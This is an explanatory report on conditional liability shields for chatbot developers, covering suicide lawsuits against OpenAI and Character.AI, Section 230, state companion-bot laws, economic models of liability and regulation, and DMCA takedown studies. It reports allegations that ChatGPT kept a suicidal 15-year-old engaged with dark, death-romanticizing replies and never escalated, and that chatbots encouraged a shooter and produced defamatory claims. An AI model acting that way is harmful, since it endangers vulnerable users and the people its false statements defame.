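# Conditional liability shields and the safety of conversational AI

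## What is a conditional liability shield, and what are chatbot companies liable for now?

A conditional liability shield, or safe harbor, is a rule that removes or reduces a company's legal liability if the company meets stated conditions. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that stores its users' uploads can avoid paying damages for their infringements if, among other things, it removes infringing material after a complaint. Legislators have offered or proposed similar shields to developers of artificial intelligence, which would protect them from some lawsuits if they publish safety reports, file policies or submit to outside audits. Some of these shields would cover chatbots, also called conversational AI, which are systems that answer people in open-ended dialogue. Chatbots include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, companion apps such as Character.AI, and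 products that offer mental health support.

A shield's value to a company depends on the company's background liability, meaning what it could expect to pay in lawsuits without the shield. Nobody can yet estimate this reliably for chatbot companies, because the suits are recent and most rulings so far concern preliminary questions.

One of those suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026. His family is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, and that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and generated dark statements designed to keep him engaged. In late March he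 wrote that he was thinking of suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that its answers romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone.

Suppose a legislature had promised OpenAI a shield if it adopted a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. Depending on how the legislature worded the promise, the Habibs might lose before seeing any internal documents, or they might face almost the same trial as they would without the shield.

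### What the family must prove without a shield

The family has to show that its account is more likely true than not. It can do so under several theories, and most families suing OpenAI plead more than one. (Wrongful death, which also appears in these suits, is the claim that lets relatives recover for a death. It still needs an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product.)

Negligence is about the company's conduct. The Habibs would have to prove that OpenAI owed Mathias a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused his death. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) starts from the principle that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a general duty of reasonable care to avoid physical harm to others. Suicide cases are harder because courts have traditionally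 treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jailers. And in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to professional help. A chatbot company can argue that it has no greater duty than the pastors did, though a family can answer that the company built and marketed a chatbot that made the danger worse.

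A design-defect claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design was unreasonably dangerous. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. In the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff must also point to a feasible safer design. For a chatbot, that might be a version that stops role-playing or hands the conversation to a person once a user mentions suicide.

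California's version of the second test is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is largely why the parties are fighting over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI has argued that it is a service, which would take product liability out of the case and leave the families to prove negligence.

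In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib told reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk, which bears on the last requirement. To show that OpenAI knew of a danger, the families can point to the company's own statement, reported by Semafor in August 2025, about eight months before Mathias died. It said that OpenAI's safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones. OpenAI could reply that it had thereby told the public, though a statement to a newspaper is a poor way to warn a teenager.

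### Forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

Full immunity from suit is the strongest protection. The company has to show only that the immunity covers both it and this kind of claim. It doesn't matter how careless the company was. The judge then ends the case, usually before discovery, when each side must hand over documents. If the judge refuses, the company can normally appeal at once instead of waiting for a verdict.

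On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Meta and TikTok could not immediately appeal a district judge's rejection of some of their arguments under Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The companies face thousands of suits over social media addiction. The court dismissed the appeals because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court left the merits undecided, so the companies must wait for the district court to finish. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a running series on Techdirt, object that the law's whole value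 was early dismissal, since the cost of litigation alone can push a website to delete lawful posts. They overstate the loss a little, because district judges can still dismiss a suit early on Section 230 grounds. But they are right that a protection loses much of its value if a company can enforce it only after years in court.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including state lawsuits. The company must persuade the judge that Congress displaced claims of this kind, either explicitly or because the state-law duty conflicts with a federal one. This is mostly an argument about the meaning of statutes, so here too the family's evidence of carelessness matters little. Preemption is narrower than immunity because it leaves federal claims alone, and because Congress often exempts some state claims from it. For the Habibs, the difference could be small. Negligence and product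 liability are state law, and if Congress displaced them without creating a federal right to sue, the family would have no law left to sue under. Congress can also preempt state law without requiring anything of companies in return, in which case the shield is not conditional.

With an affirmative defense, the family must still prove its case, but OpenAI carries the burden of proving that it met the conditions. If it succeeds, it wins even if a jury would have found it negligent. The effect of the defense depends on which facts OpenAI must prove. If the condition is that it filed a crisis protocol with a state agency, a dated receipt may resolve the matter within weeks. If the condition is that it followed the protocol in its conversations with Mathias, the chat logs become evidence, the family can demand internal records, and there may well be a trial about compliance.

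A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the family can still win after the company proves its compliance. The court accepts a conclusion, typically that the company took reasonable care, unless the family disproves it. This may change less than it seems to in a negligence case, since the family had to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. The effect depends on the law's wording. Some presumptions end as soon as the other side produces contrary evidence, while others hold until that evidence outweighs them. A legislature can also require "clear and convincing" evidence, a markedly higher standard than the usual one. A presumption that the design was sound would help the company more in a California design-defect case, because it would reverse the burden of proof that *Barker* puts on the manufacturer.

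At the bottom of the scale, compliance counts only as evidence. The burden of proof doesn't shift, and the jury weighs the company's crisis protocol along with the other evidence. This is roughly the law now. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, while they typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability.

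Even so, a company can win a case by showing that it took precautions. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, without a trial, in a suit over false statements that ChatGPT had generated about a man. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and OpenAI's extensive work to reduce such errors, which the court took as evidence that OpenAI was not negligent. A careful company therefore already has some protection, and a formal shield would mainly give it an earlier and more predictable result.

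### What the courts have decided so far

The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of confiding in a Character.AI companion modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

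*Garcia* is a weak precedent. It is one trial judge's decision, made at a stage when the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it binds no other court. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media. No appeals court will review the decision, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, as ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports. They also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas that month. The settlements show that the companies preferred paying to going to trial, but because the amounts are secret, they are little help in estimating the size of background liability.

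Conway's line between design and expression will also be hard to apply to a product whose output is almost entirely words. In the Habib case, an answer that describes Seneca's death admiringly looks like expression, while failing to end the conversation when a 15-year-old mentions suicide looks like design. The family says both followed from OpenAI's decision to build for engagement, and a court would have to decide how far back to trace the cause of the chatbot's words.

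Suits against OpenAI have multiplied since August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first of the kind (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases under common management (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and Focal News still listed the product-or-service question as central to the litigation. A separate case over two deaths is proceeding in federal court. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it for the state proceedings and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", Courthouse News reported. His ruling addressed the overlap between the state and federal suits, not the merits.

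Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot they blame. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Such claims are harder to win because a company generally isn't liable for a third party's crime unless it could have foreseen it. Chatbot companies can also be sued for defamation. In July 2026 a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents to let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over false accusations of sexual assault in its Bard chatbot's output (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

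Social media litigation is the nearest guide to roughly how much money is at stake. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed her depression on social media addiction (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). Awards of that size in all 33 suits would total $99 million. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because a jury could award much more for a death and many of the suits may settle or fail.

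State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as deception, namely that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. The attorneys general cite the company's safety commitments against it, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. If a company earns a shield by publishing its policies, and that shield does not cover suits by the state, a published policy that the company does not follow becomes evidence of deception.

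### Does Section 230 cover text that a chatbot writes?

If Section 230 covers chatbot output, chatbot companies already have a strong shield with few conditions. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. That covers Facebook when a user writes a post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. The statute also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, which on a plain reading includes a company whose model composes the sentences. The counterargument is that a model responds to users' prompts by recombining what other people have written, so the company contributes no content of its own. In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner expect the defense to be weaker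 for chatbots than for social media, and the text of the statute favors their view.

OpenAI still argued in the Raine case that Section 230 blocks the family's claims, and that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, according to TechYes. The *Garcia* ruling rested on product law and the First Amendment and does not settle whether Section 230 applies. Plaintiffs try to avoid a Section 230 defense by basing their claims on features such as emotional intimacy or weak age checks rather than on any particular sentence from the chatbot. This also keeps their claims on the design side of Conway's line between design and expression.

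### What state chatbot laws add

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws as of September 1, 2026. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to run a crisis protocol that detects suicidal statements and refers the user to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content and limiting features that foster emotional dependence, and several forbid chatbots from posing as licensed mental health professionals. California lets individuals sue over violations. Oregon will too, with damages of $1,000 per violation. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) also lists Washington as a state with a private right to sue. New York leaves enforcement to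 its attorney general. Even where a family cannot sue under these laws directly, they can matter in a wrongful death case, because a provider that ran no crisis protocol has broken a safety statute, and courts often treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

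## How does a shield change what a company does?

A company that wants to keep its costs down compares the cost of precautions with the cost of lawsuits, and a shield lowers the cost of lawsuits. Whether people end up safer depends on what the company must do to get the shield and how much it was paying out before. The numbers in the example below are invented.

### A worked example

Suppose a companion app causes $20 million of injuries a year. Safeguards, such as a crisis protocol with trained staff, would cost the company $6 million a year and cut the injuries to $8 million. Paperwork, meaning a published safety policy and an annual filing with a state agency, would cost $1 million and prevent no injuries. The safeguards are worth having because they prevent $12 million of harm for $6 million.

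The company, though, pays for only part of the harm. Some injured people never sue, and others can't prove that the chatbot caused their injury or settle for very little. If victims recover 60% of their losses on average, a company without safeguards pays them $12 million. With safeguards, it spends $6 million and pays victims $4.8 million, a total of $10.8 million, so it buys the safeguards. If victims recover only 20%, the company pays $4 million without safeguards and $7.6 million with them, so it doesn't buy them. The two options cost the same when victims recover 50%, and safeguards are cheaper above that.

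Suppose a legislature offers full immunity from these suits to any company that completes the paperwork. The company's total cost falls to $1 million. Safeguards would raise that to $7 million and save the company nothing, so it drops them. The cost of injuries goes back up to $20 million, and the victims recover none of it.

A stricter legislature might offer the same immunity only to companies that complete the paperwork and have an outsider verify their safeguards. This shield costs $7 million, which is still less than $10.8 million, so the company takes it and keeps the safeguards. The table also shows the 20% case and one in between.

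| Share of losses victims recover | No shield | Paperwork shield | Verified shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No safeguards; company pays $4m; injuries $20m | Company takes it; no safeguards; pays $1m; injuries $20m | Company declines it; pays $4m; injuries $20m |
| 40% | No safeguards; company pays $8m; injuries $20m | Company takes it; no safeguards; pays $1m; injuries $20m | Company takes it; safeguards; pays $7m; injuries $8m |
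| 60% | Safeguards; company pays $10.8m; injuries $8m | Company takes it; no safeguards; pays $1m; injuries $20m | Company takes it; safeguards; pays $7m; injuries $8m |

The verified shield makes people safer only in the 40% row. At 60%, the company already runs the safeguards, so the shield prevents no injuries and costs victims the $4.8 million they would otherwise recover. At 20%, the company declines the shield because being sued is cheaper. With these numbers, the shield changes the company's conduct only if victims recover between 35% and 50% of their losses. Victims can also benefit within that range, even though they can no longer sue. At 40%, for example, their uncompensated losses fall from $12 million to $8 million.

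The band exists because the shield also lets a company that installs the safeguards avoid paying for the $8 million of injuries they don't prevent. Courts can move a company into or out of the band by changing its background liability, which was the issue in *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court case about an internet provider's responsibility for its subscribers' piracy.

Protection weaker than full immunity can also lead a company to drop its safeguards. Suppose the paperwork earns only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and the presumption halves what victims recover, from 60% to 30%. Including the paperwork, the company now pays $7 million without safeguards and $9.4 million with them, so it still drops them.

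The verified shield also depends on reliable audits. A company could file the paperwork, skip the safeguards and hope that the auditor doesn't notice. If the auditor does notice, the company loses the shield and pays victims as before. At 60% recovery, cheating is cheaper than complying unless the auditor catches at least half of the companies that cheat. At 40%, the auditor has to catch three in four, because losing the shield costs the company less. So audits have to be most reliable in the same cases where the verified shield could do some good.

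The example makes the verified shield look better than it is by assuming that the company pays a share of all injuries, however careful it was. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts always recognized reasonable care, and the $6 million of safeguards met that standard, the safeguards alone would end the company's liability and it would have no reason to spend $7 million on the verified shield. That shield therefore appeals mainly to a company that doubts a court would recognize its care, or that fears the legal bills. The paperwork shield is attractive either way, since it costs $1 million and the safeguards cost $6 million.

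### Combining liability with regulation

Economists have studied the choice between lawsuits and safety rules for decades, and they usually recommend using both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) makes the classic argument. In its model, each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the range across all companies. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the least dangerous companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each company match its care to its own risk, but it works only to the extent that victims sue and companies can pay.

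Shavell shows that a legislature using both regulation and liability should usually set the standard lower than it would with regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above the minimum. In his numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best rule makes each spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum falls to $70, and only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm need the rule to make them spend that much. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, the best minimum is $86.12 again, and liability adds nothing.

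In this model, a company that meets the standard can still be sued, which Shavell says was generally the law. A shield removes that liability. By his formula, a company that could cause $80,000 of harm spends about $89 on care in the 90% case. If meeting the $70 minimum ended its liability, it would spend $70, and its chance of causing an accident would rise more than sixfold. A minimum that works well alongside lawsuits is therefore a bad condition for immunity from them. For chatbots, the easiest condition for a legislature to write is one that companies already have to meet, such as the crisis protocol that all twelve state companion-chatbot laws require. Granting immunity for meeting that condition would lead to little new care and remove the reason to do better.

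Shavell's argument depends on victims who don't sue and companies that can't pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on either. In its model, companies don't know in advance how much care a court will require. A company that falls short pays for the whole accident, and one that meets the standard pays nothing, so a little extra care can save a company the full cost of an accident. Companies with a fairly good idea of the standard therefore take more care than it requires, to be safe. Companies with almost no idea of the standard take too little care, because a bit more would hardly change their chance of winning in court.

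A minimum standard helps when companies are unsure how much care courts will require, since they then know that no court will accept less. It makes matters worse if companies are already taking too much care. Here too the best minimum is below the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the proof needs one more assumption, which they call mild. Kolstad and colleagues' example of an unsettled legal standard was genetic engineering. Chatbots are a good example now, because courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, and the model would predict too little care from their makers. But it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is enough to produce that result.

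The model also assumes that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly and that courts can require more. A shield would prevent courts from doing so. That would remove the uncertainty but leave the company with no legal reason to exceed a minimum that the legislature had deliberately set low.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a formal economic argument for letting compliance end liability. Courts sometimes hold safe companies liable by mistake. Fear of this can keep a company from launching a product that would do the public more good than it earns the company. A regulator can prevent this by examining companies beforehand and exempting the ones it finds safe. Full protection is best if the regulator never mistakes a dangerous company for a safe one, or if the product does more good than harm even when a dangerous company makes it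 carelessly. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce the damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs but not airplanes.

The wider dispute over whether AI should have shields is partly about which of these a chatbot resembles. But the argument holds only if the regulator learns something about the product before granting protection. An agency that accepts a filing without reviewing it learns nothing about whether the chatbot is dangerous.

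Learning more costs money, and ordinary liability has an advantage here. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that regulators normally check conduct whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas courts examine it only after an injury. A shield can keep some of this advantage if it is an affirmative defense, so that the company doesn't have to prove its safeguards worked unless somebody sues, but this gives the company less certainty.

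### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Legislatures favor paperwork because they can check it. An official can confirm in a minute that a company has filed a crisis protocol, but would need to read a great many conversations to judge how well a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers. Employers also find some parts of their staff's work easier to check than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why people who are paid for the work that is easy to measure tend to neglect the rest. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

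Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the opponents could be right. In their model, a building contractor divides limited attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor gives all his attention to speed. When the unmeasured work is essential, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

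The proof assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same attention, and that the contractor will do some of each without a bonus. The first assumption doesn't fit a large chatbot company well, because the company can hire a compliance department without taking engineers off safety work. In the worked example, the safeguards disappear because immunity eliminates the money the company used to save by preventing injuries, not because paperwork crowds them out. If the legislature had paid the company $2 million to do the paperwork and left it open to lawsuits, the company at 60% recovery would have taken the money and kept the safeguards. A paperwork shield is therefore worse than a bonus for paperwork, because it removes the crude reward that lawsuits provide for safety that no official can measure.

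Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain that rewarding measurable work is a good idea when doing it makes the unmeasured work easier. That could happen here. A company that has to write down its crisis protocol may discover that it doesn't really have one, and records kept for an auditor may help its engineers find failures.

### Companies that can't pay, and companies with a name to protect

All of this assumes that the company has enough money to be worth suing. A start-up with $5 million to lose will never spend $6 million on safeguards to protect it, whatever share of their losses a court awards to victims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of this "judgment-proof" problem, since they often come from young companies with little money. A verified shield doesn't solve the problem, because a company with little to fear from lawsuits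 won't pay much for protection from them. In Shavell's model, liability stops helping in such cases and a mandatory standard is needed instead.

No award can compensate a person who has died. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) shows that when compensation is only partial, as with death or serious injury, negligence law alone is inefficient and combining it with regulation may be best.

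Reputation works in the opposite direction, because a company may keep its safeguards after it gets immunity if injuries also drive away customers. In the worked example, the company with a paperwork shield keeps them only if each dollar of injury costs it more than 50 cents in lost business. Losses that large seem unlikely when the injuries happen in private conversations. Lawsuits are one of the main ways the public finds out about such conversations, so a shield that ends a case before discovery also protects the company's reputation.

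Many chatbots involve two companies, one that trains the model and another that builds the app, and reputation may affect them differently. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which only the app companies suffer when something goes wrong. The company that trains the AI model still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model earns it higher fees, but it may invest too little because others keep part of the gain. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking, but not catastrophic ones.

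Rules that apply only to the app company may make this worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak safety requirement on the app company can leave the final product less safe than no requirement would. The provider knows that the app company must reach the minimum, so it cuts its own safety work and leaves the app company to make up the difference. Stronger requirements on both companies avoid this. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect and attributes it to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs and competition, so the effect is a risk to watch for rather than an established result. A shield is also voluntary, unlike the rules in either model, so an app company could refuse it if the provider left it too much of the safety work.

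### Over-removal

A shield can lead a company to take too little care, but it can also make the company too cautious if the company keeps its protection by removing anything that might be unlawful.

Take a platform that is deciding whether to keep a user's post. Let *p* be the chance that the post is unlawful, *L* what the platform would have to pay for keeping an unlawful post, and *v* what a lawful post is worth to the platform, mostly in advertising. Keeping the post costs the platform *p* × *L* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *v*. The platform removes the post when

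*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *v*, or equivalently *p* > *v* / (*L* + *v*).

Suppose that *L* is $750, the usual minimum for statutory damages per work in US copyright law, and that *v* is $5, an invented figure. The platform then removes anything with more than about a 0.7% chance of being unlawful. If 1,000 posts each have a 1% chance, it removes them all, including about 990 lawful ones. This makes sense for the platform because it gives up $4,950 of value to avoid $7,500 of liability.

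Under the copyright safe harbor's complaint procedure, known as notice and takedown, the platform's liability is roughly zero before a complaint, so it has no reason to remove anything. After a complaint, *L* rises to $750, and the platform will remove the post even if it knows that 99% of such complaints are wrong. It also won't pay someone $10 to investigate the complaint, because removing the post costs it at most $5.

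The platform counts only its own $5. If a lawful post is worth $50 in total, including the benefits to its author and readers, and an unlawful one does $750 of harm, the public would want the platform to remove only posts with more than a 6.25% chance of being unlawful. Hamdani argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that full liability would lead internet providers to censor too much, because their incentives differ from those of their users. Hua and Spier (2024) find in *Holding Platforms Liable* that when harmful businesses can't pay for the harm they do, a platform that screens businesses should bear some liability, but possibly less than the full remaining harm. A platform liable for all of it might screen too aggressively, because it ignores what honest businesses gain from being there.

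The result depends heavily on how often anybody sues. If only one unlawful post in a hundred leads to a payment, the platform's expected liability per unlawful post is $7.50, and it removes only posts with more than a 40% chance of being unlawful. Platforms can also make money from the wrongdoers. Spier and Van Loo (2025) stress this incentive and the feasibility of automated monitoring in arguing that economics does not justify a broad shield for platforms.

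However, automated monitoring also makes mistakes. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a stricter filter catches more infringing uploads but also wrongly blocks more lawful ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of infringing uploads and wrongly blocks 9% of lawful ones. If 950 of every 1,000 uploads are lawful, it blocks 45 infringing uploads and about 86 lawful ones, so roughly two-thirds of the uploads it blocks are lawful.

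De Chiara and colleagues propose that platforms lose the automatic protection they now get for prompt removal and have to filter uploads themselves. Copyright owners would pay a penalty when a platform challenged a complaint and a court agreed that it was wrong, and the penalty would rise with the damages the owner stood to win. Owners would then have a reason to check before complaining, and platforms would have a reason to fight bad complaints. De Chiara and colleagues concede that the regulator would need a great deal of information, some of which it would have to get from the platforms and copyright owners themselves.

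## What did the copyright safe harbor make companies do?

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, is one of the few conditional shields that researchers have studied closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared mass copying online, and technology companies, who feared liability for what their users copied. A company that ignores Section 512's conditions breaks no law, but it has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, which allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement.

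### Notice, removal and restoration

Section 512 has separate shields for different kinds of service. The shield for websites that store users' uploads works through an exchange of notices. If a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog, she can send the blogging platform a signed notice that identifies the picture, says where it is, gives her contact details and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The platform must then remove the picture "expeditiously", a word the statute doesn't define. The platform has no duty to look for the picture before she complains.

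The platform tells the blogger, who can send a counter-notice. The blogger must give a name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture 10 to 14 business days later, unless she sues first. If the platform follows these steps, the blogger can't sue it over the removal either.

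The two sides take different risks. The photographer swears that she has authority to act for the copyright owner, but her claim that the picture infringes is not under oath. She can owe damages for a knowing falsehood but not an honest mistake. The blogger swears to the substance of the dispute and risks a lawsuit. Even if the blogger is plainly right, the picture stays down for at least two weeks.

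The platform must also register an agent to receive notices, act on infringement it already knows about, and not profit directly from infringement it can control. Any company that wants any of the shields must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". The statute doesn't specify how many infringements that takes. This policy is most of what the shield requires of an internet provider that only carries data, because such a provider has nothing to remove.

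### How much companies removed

Companies removed almost everything that copyright owners asked them to. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, counted the notices in Lumen, a public archive where Google and other companies send the removal requests they receive. The notices rose from about 125,000 in 2011 to 1.31 million in 2015, and the links they listed rose from 3.8 million to 565 million. Google reported removing 97.5% of the links in 2011 and 2012 and more than 98% in 2015. Microsoft's Bing removed 99.77% in late 2018. Twitter removed a smaller share, 74%, in late 2015.

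A 98% removal rate could mean that nearly all the notices were right, or that nobody checked them. Finding out requires reading the notices, as Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) did in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* for two samples from 2013, of 1,732 and 1,826 requests. They drew one sample from more than 108 million requests, mostly about Google's web search, and the other from requests about Google Image Search. They also surveyed or interviewed about three dozen companies and copyright owners.

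Every request in the web search sample appeared to come from an automated system, and nearly 30% were questionable. The clearest fault, found in about one request in 25, was a link that didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full six months of data would contain about 4.5 million such requests. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had identified the work or the offending material well enough. Some of the rest targeted possible fair use, which is legal unlicensed copying, such as quotation in a review. If Google's removal rate in 2013 was about 98%, at least a quarter of all the requests were both questionable and successful.

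The image search requests came from less professional senders, and 70% raised serious questions. Besides the faults already mentioned, some senders may not have owned the copyright, and others complained about things that copyright doesn't protect. Google removed 58.8% of the links in these requests, so it evidently checked them more closely. But even if it granted every sound request, it must also have granted about four in ten of the questionable ones.

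Critics objected to both the sample and the definitions. All the coded requests concerned one company's search services, which link to material but don't host it. Websites that store uploads may receive better or worse notices. One individual sent 53% of the image requests. If all of that person's requests were questionable, about 37% of everybody else's were. A "questionable" request may also be valid, since a notice that describes a film vaguely can still point to a pirated copy, and no court ruled on any of these requests. Urban and colleagues published a reply in 2017. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society survey of the research calls the reply very persuasive, though the survey's author used to work on removals at Google.

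Other studies suggest that the estimated share of faulty notices depends heavily on the sample and on what counts as a fault. Seng applied a narrower definition to three million notices sent to Google between 2011 and 2015, mostly looking for faults that a computer can detect. At least 5.5% lacked a description of the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained empty requests, dead links or the wrong website. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018), as summarized in the Stanford survey, examined requests against 9,890 Israeli web addresses. Two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright and came mostly from one person who wanted to remove damaging information. Of the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringement and only about 5% targeted material that was probably lawful.

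So the share of wrong notices could be anywhere from a few percent to well over a quarter, depending on who sends them. Even a few percent means millions of wrong requests a year. But most requests are valid even at the higher estimate, so a company that rejected them all would protect a lot of piracy. Copyright owners complain that the procedure removes too little, because new copies appear as fast as old ones are taken down. The MPAA (2018), the film studios' trade group, told regulators that its members had to send notices about millions of items a year, while individual filmmakers and photographers often couldn't afford to search for copies.

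### Notices that were certainly wrong

Some researchers avoided the argument about definitions by sending notices they knew were false. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the most famous Dutch authors, through ten internet providers. The web page said the text was in the public domain, meaning its copyright had expired. The group then complained in the name of an invented copyright owner, and seven of the ten removed or blocked the text.

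Researchers at Oxford tried the same trick with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The British provider removed it without question. The American provider asked the complainant for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, including one made under penalty of perjury. In India, Rishabh Dara sent companies increasingly unreasonable requests, and some removed material he hadn't mentioned.

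These experiments are small and old, and most took place outside the United States, so they don't give a rate of wrongful removal under section 512. But they show companies removing material that a minute's reading would have cleared, as the removal inequality predicts when a lawful post is worth little to the company. The American provider's answer is a single case, but it suggests that a condition on the complainant can screen out some false complaints that the company won't pay to check, because a prankster who is happy to send an email may be unwilling to sign a statement under penalty of perjury.

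### Why so few people object

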